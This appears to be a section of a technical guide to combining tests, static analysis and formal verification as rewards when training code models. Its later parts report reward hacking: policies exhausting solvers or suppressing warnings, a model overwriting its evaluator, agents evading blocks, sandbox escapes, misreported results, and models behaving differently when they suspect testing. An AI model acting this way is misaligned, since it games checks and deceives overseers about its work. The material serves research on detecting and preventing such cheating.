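| Parse | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 900 |
| Analyse | 900 | 1 | 900 | 630 |
| Test | 630 | 5 | 3,150 | 189 |
| Prove | 189 | 60 | 11,340 | – |
| All | – | – | 15,400 | – |

Running all four checks on every program would take 1,000 × 66.01 = 66,010 seconds, so the cascade saves 77% of that time. Proofs still take about three quarters of the remaining time.

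Tan checked Dafny programs in two stages. The system first compiled each program with verification switched off, then sent only those that compiled to the verifier. One run still made an estimated 199,662 verifier calls. At the hypothetical 60 seconds per call, these would occupy one processor for 139 days, or 128 processors for about 26 hours.

*AutoVecCoder* (2026) describes a cascade of checks for training a model to write fast code. Each program has 20 seconds to pass a functional check. Programs that pass go on to a speed measurement with a 150-second limit, which the system repeats three times to reduce noise.

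### What stopping early hides

A false alarm at an early stage prevents a correct program from earning credit at the later ones. Suppose the reward is a quarter of a point for each check passed:

| Program | Stops at | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not parse | Parsing | 0 | −1.18 |
| Correct, with a false alarm | Analysis | 0.25 | −0.51 |
| Broken, no warning | Tests | 0.5 | +0.17 |
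| Correct, no warning | Passes everything | 1 | +1.52 |

Training makes the broken program more likely and the correct program with the false alarm less likely. In the example with 1,000 programs, the analyser stops 270. If its warnings are unrelated to the test results, 81 of those would have passed their tests.

Giving credit for early stages can also train the policy to pass only those stages. Tan's cascade gave a reward of 0.1 for a program that compiled but did not verify, and the policy partly converged on templates that compiled without proving anything.

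The cascade also leaves 811 of the 1,000 programs without a proof verdict. Some of these may fail a test but be provable. Such programs often point to a weak specification or a faulty test, but the trainer will never find them because the cascade doesn't try to prove them.

Skipping a check leaves the reward unchanged if the result could not have affected it. For example, if proofs count only after the tests pass, the proof can be skipped once a test fails. But a weighted sum counts the proof whether or not the tests pass, so skipping it and adding nothing scores it as a failure.

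*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) applies a similar rule within a single proof, treating every step after an error as wrong too. This makes sense because the later steps build on the error. A proof does not depend on a test result in this way, so a failed test is weaker evidence about the checks that would have followed.

### Other orders and random samples

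If two checks reject programs independently, a short calculation shows which should come first. Let c be a check's cost and p the share of programs that pass it:

```
check 1 first:   c_1 + p_1 · c_2
check 2 first:   c_2 + p_2 · c_1

check 1 first is cheaper when   c_1 / (1 − p_1)  <  c_2 / (1 − p_2)
```

Each side is the time spent per rejected program. The analyser takes 1 / 0.3 = 3.3 seconds per rejection and the tests take 5 / 0.7 = 7.1 seconds, so the analyser should run first. But the difference is small, as the next table shows.

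| Schedule | Total seconds | Programs sent to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Every check on every program | 66,010 | 1,000 |
| Parse, analyse, test, prove | 15,400 | 189 |
| Parse, test, analyse, prove | 16,120 | 189 |
| Analyse and test everything that parses, then prove what passes both | 16,750 | 189 |
| Analyse and test everything that parses, then prove what passes its tests | 21,610 | 270 |
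| Analyse and test everything that parses, then prove all of it in a random fifth of tasks | 16,210 | 180 |

Analysing and testing every program that parses takes only 9% more compute than the strict cascade, and a false alarm from static analysis no longer prevents a program from being tested. Sending programs with warnings to the verifier as well takes 40% more compute than the cascade, which may be worthwhile if the designer lets a proof override a warning.

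The last schedule runs about as many proofs as the cascade, but on a random sample that includes programs that failed their tests. The trainer should sample whole tasks, because GRPO compares programs within a task. If the trainer instead proved one program in five and gave the others 0 for the proof, two identical programs could get different rewards. Sampling one task in five means that the other four fifths provide no training signal from proofs.

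This schedule is hypothetical. The closest evidence comes from arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, where occasional use of a perfect checker mostly prevented plateaus but not collapses. A small sample of proofs may therefore be enough to find problems but not to correct them.

Another untested option is to attempt proofs only for groups in which every program passes its tests without a warning. These groups would otherwise produce no update, so differences in proof verdicts within a group would be especially useful.

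### How long checks take in practice

*RollPacker* (2025) reports that, for a 14-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, generating rollouts took about 70% of each training step, updating the model took 21% to 23%, and computing rewards took 5% to 13%. These figures cover mathematics, code and tasks graded by another model. In the code experiments, about 5% of prompts reached the 30-second limit on a test. Once the system had shortened generation, these slow runs raised the reward stage's share to nearly 22% of training time.

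Proof checking took a similarly modest share of training time in Ma and colleagues' experiments. A training step for their largest model took about an hour on Dafny programs. The policy update took just over half of that and generation about a third, leaving roughly ten minutes at most for computing rewards, including every verifier call. The verification time limit was 30 seconds for Dafny and 90 seconds for Nagini, which was about three times as slow.

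A cascade that saves 77% of checking time may therefore save a much smaller share of training time. If computing rewards takes 13% of a step's time, the cascade shortens the step by only 10%. Replacing tests with Pylint made one model's rollouts about 9% faster, a similar saving. Ma and colleagues found that lowering the verifier's time limit did not shorten a step, because most verifier calls ran while the model was still generating other rollouts.

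Nagini takes a long time to start, so they also kept its processes running between calls, which made calls roughly ten times as fast. When the policy resubmitted an identical program within a step, the system reused the earlier verdict.

### Running checks in the background

RollPacker also overlaps checking with generation. It starts testing each program as soon as it is generated but, unlike an asynchronous system, waits for the whole batch before updating the policy.

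*Sandman* (2026) describes asynchronous training of software agents, with data from 122 production runs. When an agent finishes, the system applies its patch in a separate sandbox and runs the tests. The learner updates the policy from groups whose rollouts have all been graded, while other rollouts continue. Delays still matter because a waiting rollout occupies one of a limited number of slots. A slow proof could similarly delay a whole group.

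*LEGO-RL* (2026) compares synchronous and asynchronous training for coding agents. In 7.5 hours, synchronous training completed three steps and asynchronous training completed seven. Adjusted for a difference in computing speed, the estimated time per step was 1.9 hours for synchronous training and 1.0 for asynchronous. Agents' rollouts were the main bottleneck, so most of the gain probably came from generating rollouts while the model was being updated. The comparison therefore does not measure the benefit of running tests in the background.

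Asynchronous training uses some rollouts from an older version of the policy. RollPacker argues that this often lowers accuracy and stability, so it keeps training synchronous.

Background checking can also change which tasks the policy learns from. If the trainer updates on the first groups to finish and discards the rest, tasks with slow proofs will gradually disappear from training. RollPacker, which handles a similar problem with long responses, starts 25% more prompts than it needs, keeps the first to finish, and queues the rest for a later round that waits for every prompt to finish. A trainer could queue tasks with slow proofs in the same way, although RollPacker does this only for long responses.

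### When a check gives no answer

A trainer can score a missing verdict as a failure, give it a neutral value, leave the program out of that signal's comparison, or use a reward model to predict the verdict. Suppose the verifier proves program A, reports unproved obligations for B and D, and times out on C. The next table shows the proof signal's advantages when the trainer normalises that signal separately, as GDPO does before combining signals.

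| Treatment of C | Value for C | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Neutral | 0.5 | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Left out | none | +1.41 | −0.71 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Predicted, 80% likely to be provable | 0.8 | +1.21 | −0.99 | +0.77 | −0.99 |

The value of 0.5 was meant to be neutral, but it rewards the timeout because it is above the group's average. Leaving C out neither rewards nor penalizes it, which is still better than the penalty for B and D. A policy that cannot find a proof could therefore gain by writing code that exhausts the solver, such as by adding awkward arithmetic. Using a prediction has the same weakness if the policy can write programs that look provable but always time out. These incentives follow from how the reward is calculated, but whether a policy would learn to exploit them is an open question.

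How to handle a missing verdict depends largely on whether the policy can cause it. If it can, scoring the case as a failure is usually safest. Otherwise, the trainer should leave the program out.

Code that does not parse is the policy's error, so it should count as a failure. But an analyser can also fail on valid code, perhaps because the code uses new syntax. The trainer can tell the two cases apart by running the language's own parser first.

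When a task has no specification, every solution sampled for it lacks a proof verdict. If the reward is a weighted sum, any constant score for the missing proof cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If the reward is a product, scoring the missing proof as 0 makes every reward 0 and hides any differences in test results, so the trainer should drop the proof term for that task.

Sandbox failures are outside the policy's control unless its code crashes the sandbox. *Code-A1* (2026) describes a system that retries a failed execution up to five times, waiting 60 seconds between attempts, and then gives a reward of 0. The paper states that this produces an advantage of zero because all the samples in the group have the same reward. That holds if the failure affects the entire group. If seven of eight programs pass and the sandbox fails to run the eighth, a reward of 0 gives the eighth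 an advantage of −2.65.

Flaky tests, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same program, need a different remedy. It is better to run the tests repeatedly on the reference solution before training, and repair or remove the unstable ones, than to retry them during training. Suppose the trainer runs a test up to three times and accepts any pass. A correct program that fails the test 10% of the time would then be rejected only 0.1% of the time, but a program with a timing bug that fails half its runs would pass 87.5% of the time instead of 50%.

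### What timeouts teach the policy

Both Tan and Ma et al. count a solver timeout as a failure to verify. This avoids rewarding programs that run out the solver's time limit, but it penalises correct programs whose proofs are hard to find.

Suppose a task asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n, and the specification defines that sum recursively. One program adds the numbers in a loop. Its invariant closely follows the definition, so the solver quickly finds a proof. Another program returns n(n + 1)/2, which is faster, but proving it correct requires an induction argument that the policy may not supply. If the solver times out on the formula, training will favour the loop, and the policy will learn to write the program that is easier to verify even though it is slower.

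This example is hypothetical. A shorter time limit would strengthen the effect, because fewer of the harder proofs would finish in time. Kim and Yun limited Lean to 15 seconds, half the time Ma and colleagues allowed for Dafny.

A preference for easy proofs is useful if people must read the code and reverify it after every change, but it is a drawback if the harder program is faster or uses less memory. It does the most damage when the policy also writes the specification, as it did in the experiments of Yan and colleagues, because it can then leave out whatever is hard to prove.

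A policy could also adapt to an assistant that writes its proofs. Ma and colleagues warn that if a poor suggestion from their proof assistant could lower the reward, training would favour programs that a weak assistant can easily annotate. They prevent this by keeping the better of the two scores. The policy did not seem to become dependent on the assistant, since it wrote an average of 7.00 lines of proof per program with the assistant and 7.11 without.

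A time limit also makes the verdict depend on the machine. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, a 32-billion-parameter model solved 0.57% of problems within 0.1 seconds by calibrated measurements, but 18.71% when the programs ran in a local sandbox. For the 7-billion-parameter models, local timing reversed the ranking, putting the baseline ahead of the model trained to write fast code. The 0.1-second limit is extremely short, and the verdict would depend less on the machine under a generous limit.

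Time limits for tests can adapt to the task. *RollPacker* describes a limit of 1.5 times the slowest correct run so far, kept between 2 and 30 seconds. If that run took 4 seconds, the limit is 6 seconds, so the system stops a correct program that needs 7 and gives it no reward. The stopped program also can't raise the limit for later ones. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) uses a more generous limit of three times the reference solution's running time, kept between 10 and 30 seconds.

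Solver time is harder to predict from a reference, because a small change to a program can make its proof much harder. A trainer can estimate how much good code the time limit rejects by occasionally rerunning a random sample of timed-out programs with a limit ten times as long. The trainer can then compare those that the solver proves on the rerun with programs that verified quickly, to see what kind of code the original limit discourages.

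## Checking whether the combined reward produced better code

If a trainer grades a policy with the same checks that supplied its reward, the grade can rise because the code improved or because the policy learned to exploit the checks' mistakes. REAL's perfect security score had this weakness because the same detector provided both the reward and the score. The trainer needs new tasks, different checks and comparison runs to tell which happened.

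### Checks that training never used

Each reward signal needs a substitute for evaluation that makes different mistakes. The tests should come from other people or another generator, and include real attacks where security matters. The static analyser should use different rules. To check the proofs, the trainer can run the verified programs on tests and measure how many wrong answers their specifications reject.

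A substitute that finds nothing wrong may be broken. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, a tool for checking data formats got a seemingly perfect result, accepting none of 80 faulty inputs, because it could not parse any of them. An analyser that crashes on every program would also report no warnings. The trainer should first run each substitute on programs known to be good or bad.

The same paper describes a way to find out which part of a checker matters, by adding requirements one at a time and counting how many of 100 wrong toy programs still pass. A checker that accepted the right answer in printed output passed 55 of them. Requiring the function to return the answer cut this to 26, and adding hidden tests cut it to 0.

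The trainer should keep two sets of held-out tasks, one for choosing settings and checkpoints and the other for a single final measurement. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints on the final set would make the result too high.

People should also review a random sample of programs without knowing which reward produced them. They should read the code itself, not just the model's account of it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) at first thought several reports of cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were grader errors, because the model's explanations sounded honest, but on a closer look found that the model had misreported numbers used in its own code.

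### Counting programs that satisfy everything

Suppose 80% of a policy's programs work and 80% are secure. Of every 100 programs, 20 don't work and 20 are insecure. If these are the same 20 programs, the other 80 are both working and secure. If they are different programs, 40 have a fault and only 60 are good. For a working share F and a secure share S, the possible range is:

```
max(0, F + S − 1)  ≤  share with both  ≤  min(F, S)
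```

With three properties at 80% each, the share that has all three could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Separate averages can therefore favour the wrong policy:

| Policy | Working | Secure | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 80% | 62% |
| Q | 76% | 76% | 74% |

P has the higher average on each property, but Q writes 12 more usable programs in every 100. The trainer should still report the share for each property to show which one needs work.

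A program must both work and be secure to count as a success. If a policy makes several attempts at a task, a working but insecure program and a secure program that doesn't work do not together count as a success.

If a check returns no verdict for some programs, the share that passes all three checks can only be given as a range. Suppose that, of 500 programs, 300 pass the tests, static analysis and formal verification, 150 fail at least one, and 50 pass the tests and static analysis but time out in the verifier. The share that passes all three is then between 60% and 70%, depending on how many of the 50 are provable.

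### Removing one signal at a time

To find out what a signal contributes, the trainer can retrain the model without it and compare the results on held-out checks. The next table gives invented results for a reward made from tests, an analyser and a verifier.

| Signals in the reward | Held-out programs with every property |
|---|---|
| All three | 58% |
| Analyser and verifier | 31% |
| Tests and verifier | 57% |
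| Tests and analyser | 56% |
| Tests only | 44% |
| None (untrained) | 30% |

Removing the analyser from the reward lowers the score by 1 point and removing the verifier lowers it by 2, but removing both lowers it by 14. The two tools catch many of the same defects, so either one can largely make up for the loss of the other. The trainer could save money by dropping the verifier, but should not drop both. This overlap would be easy to miss without the tests-only run, which removes both tools.

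Removing a signal also makes the others more influential, since GRPO divides by the spread of the total reward. If the results improve, the removed signal may have been inaccurate, or it may have been accurate but reduced the tests' influence. To help separate these explanations, the trainer can do another run that keeps the signal but shuffles its verdicts among the rollouts for each task, which preserves their spread but destroys their information. If the real verdicts do no better than the shuffled ones, the policy isn't learning anything useful from the signal.

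Every comparison needs several random seeds. Suppose the full reward scores 3, 1, −1, 4 and 3 points higher than the version without the analyser in five pairs of runs. The average gain is 2 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 4.5, so the analyser may have contributed nothing. A small average difference wouldn't prove that a signal is useless, either. The trainer should decide beforehand how large a drop in score would matter, as Zhang did in the leaky-suite experiment.

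The runs should also use equal compute. If a training step takes 10 minutes with tests alone and 12.5 minutes with all three signals, 100 hours allows 600 steps in the first case and 480 in the second. Comparing the runs at step 480 shows which reward improves the policy more per update, while comparing them after 100 hours shows which makes better use of the machines. The evaluation should give each policy the same number of attempts per task.

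### What the curves look like when training goes wrong

The trainer can calculate the reward twice with the same formula, once from the training checks and once from the held-out checks. The difference between the two rewards is similar to what *Before the Model Learns the Bug* calls the reward-correctness gap. In one of that paper's simulations, a search procedure earned an average reward of 0.97 from a faulty mathematics checker, while a stricter checker accepted only 15% of the answers.

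The table below shows an invented training run with several faults at once. The policy writes its own specifications as well as its code.

| Step | Reward, training checks | Reward, held-out checks | Groups where analyser verdicts differ | Median lines per program | Warning-suppression comments per 100 programs | Wrong answers that specifications reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 62% | 34 | 1 | 64% |
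| 100 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 30% | 33 | 1 | 62% |
| 200 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 6% | 27 | 4 | 50% |
| 300 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 2% | 19 | 11 | 37% |
| 400 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1% | 12 | 25 | 22% |

The training and held-out rewards both rise until step 200. From step 200 to step 300, only the training reward rises, which Gupta and Joshi call a plateau. After step 300, the held-out reward falls while the training reward keeps rising, which they call divergence. A trainer who saw only the training reward, in the second column, would think the run was going well.

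| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, held-out quality stalls | The policy is exploiting a gap in a check, or has memorised the training tasks | Inspect programs that only the training checks accept, then repair the check or add tasks |
| One signal saturates early | The policy has mastered the signal, or found an easy way around it | If the mastery is real, keep the signal as a safeguard; otherwise close the gap |
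| Programs shrink | Empty or partial programs draw few warnings | Give credit for clean code only if the program passes its tests |
| Warnings disappear while suppression comments multiply | The analyser obeys comments that the policy writes | Strip the comments before the analysis |
| Specifications reject fewer wrong answers | Weak specifications are easier to prove | Fix the specification, or reward its strength as well as the proof |

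A policy may write shorter programs because it is leaving out unnecessary code, so shorter programs aren't always worse. The trainer can check this by measuring the length of only the programs that pass the held-out tests. If those are as long as before, the drop in length comes from programs that fail.

The first symptom has two likely causes, and running both sets of checks on both old and new tasks can separate them. Here are two invented outcomes:

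| Tasks | Exploited checks: training checks | Exploited checks: held-out checks | Memorised tasks: training checks | Memorised tasks: held-out checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tasks | 90% | 62% | 90% | 86% |
| New tasks | 88% | 60% | 63% | 60% |

In the first outcome, the pass rate depends on the checks, and in the second it depends on the tasks. A stricter held-out suite produces some gap between the checks even before training, so the trainer should look at how much the gap has grown during training.

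Cheating can also become rarer during training and then return. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a small model could overwrite the program that evaluated it. Its early attempts to do so failed and became less frequent, but later ones succeeded, until it was cheating in 99.9% of rollouts and solving 1.2% of the problems. When the researchers reduced the advantage of rollouts in which the model's internal activity resembled taking a shortcut, cheating fell to 24.9% and the share of problems solved rose to 12.0%.

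Closing the loophole itself can work better. In another study in the survey, more secure graders cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering the share of tasks solved. The trainer should still watch for exploits after such a repair. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how the Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions, and its agents then tried other commands to get around the block.

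Automated searches for cheating are useful but incomplete. One detector in the survey reached an F1 score of only 0.63 on artificial examples, even when it could compare ten attempts at once. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models broke into real systems during security evaluations, but the search missed a set of transcripts in which the company later found a fourth incident.

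### A reporting protocol for three signals

Studies of this kind rarely describe their checkers in enough detail for others to reproduce the errors, so Gupta and Joshi propose a list of what every study should report. The next table applies their six themes to a reward made from tests, an analyser and a verifier.

| Theme | What to report for this reward |
|---|---|
| Verifier | The origin of the tests, the versions and settings of the analyser and verifier, all time limits, how many programs each signal could judge, and the separate checks for the final evaluation |
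| Verifier error | Each signal's false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own programs, at the start and end of training; whether the errors repeat; how many outputs were invalid |
| Training | Held-out reward beside training reward, the final and the best checkpoint, results for one attempt and for several, and every seed |
| Evaluation | More than one model family, runs with random and format-only rewards, tasks published after the models' training cutoff, and results by task and by type of defect |
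| Rewards without trusted labels | If the policy writes its own tests or specifications, how often the resulting rewards are right |
| Data and release | An audit of the reference solutions, a check for cheating in any example solutions used for training, and the raw verdicts and code |

Reviewers need to measure the signals' errors again after training because the policy now writes different programs, but this gets harder as the policy improves and bad programs become rarer. If 90% of the final programs are good, a random sample of 200 contains only about 20 bad ones. If the tests accept 10 of those, the 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 30% to 70%. To narrow it, reviewers will need a larger sample, or extra programs from tasks where the signals disagree.

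A run with random rewards changed how researchers interpret gains in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a standard benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. A trainer who tested only the correct reward would have credited it with the whole 29.1-point gain. The gains largely vanished on newer problems, and Llama models improved little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the benchmark, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each.

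Results by task can reveal losses that don't appear in an average. In one set of experiments, models that graded themselves lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gained it for only 0.7%, although their success rate on a single attempt stayed level or rose. This can happen when a model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes.

Gupta and Joshi designed their list around one verifier at a time. With three signals, the trainer should also report the formula that combines them, how often each verdict is missing, and the combined reward's false-positive rate, because the signals may miss some of the same bugs.

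### Whether cheating spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models trained in coding environments with loopholes learned to cheat and then misbehaved in unrelated situations, for example by sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced this effect in *Shallow Beliefs* with the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained it with GRPO on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, and hinted in the prompt at ways to pass. They then measured its behaviour in varied conversations with an automated auditor and in two scenarios where it could gain by harming someone.

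Misbehaviour rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to cheat. Reinforcement learning on code alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the rise.

Jose and Stastny also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt describes cheating as acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat, but elsewhere it misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to cheat. In another independent replication in 2026, Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the remedy on the models they tested. Nobody has yet explained why the results differ.

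Trying to change the model's view of cheating before reinforcement learning increased its misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as helpful to developers. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, but after learning to cheat it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misbehaviour in four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without the documents. If the documents had no effect, the chance of those four runs having the four highest scores would be 1 in 126, which matches the reported p-value of 0.008.

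These experiments made cheating unusually easy to learn, and by the end the models that learned it cheated almost every time. A policy can also pass a weak test with code that is unintentionally wrong. Zhang notes that such accidental false positives lack the deliberate cheating that seems to drive the spread, but did not test whether this protects the model.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models which learned to cheat in its test environment also cheated in domains they had not trained on. According to Gupta and Joshi, six models in the same experiments were trained on example solutions, only 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A trainer who starts from another model's solutions should therefore check them for cheating first.

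### Recent measurements of cheating

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every leading model it tested exploited gaps in its instructions or checks, and that training models to reason with reinforcement learning substantially raised the rate. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models new software problems in an environment that didn't contain the answers. Nearly every model still looked for an answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models learned to do this in training environments that leaked answers, but observing finished models cannot establish how they learned it.

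Such behaviour can inflate a coding score. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, ran the same models in a standard test environment and a stricter one. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 91.2% of tasks in the first and 82.0% in the second. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the study's largest gap between the two environments, on SWE-bench Pro. Cursor says the model's standard score on that benchmark reflected access to known fixes as well as coding ability.

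Newer models sometimes cheat much less, but the rate depends heavily on the test. In November 2026, Anthropic reported results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by leaving the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Outside measurements of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, come from the security company Gray Swan (reported in Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*), the Center for AI Safety's CheatBench (reported in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*), and peralice.

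| Measurement | Opus 5.5's rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: leaving a weakened sandbox | 3.3% |
| Gray Swan: reward hacking | 4.1% |
| CheatBench: shortcuts on tasks | 11% |
| peralice: cheating in environments that tempt the model | about 30% |

The highest rate is about nine times the lowest, so a single percentage is hard to interpret without a description of the tasks. Comparisons within one test are more useful. Gray Swan's rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

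If the held-out set includes coding tasks that have no honest solution, a trainer can measure cheating directly, because any pass on those tasks must come from a shortcut. The prompt's wording affects the result. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of tests on two Claude models, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems with no special prompt and on 20.0% when the prompt discouraged it. For Opus 4.6, the rates were 45.0% and 37.5%.

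Models may also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than its other recent models, which makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. In a quick experiment that peralice calls very tentative, adding one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. With the same line, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. A low rate on an obvious test may therefore understate how often a model cheats in ordinary work, so held-out tasks should resemble that work as closely as possible.
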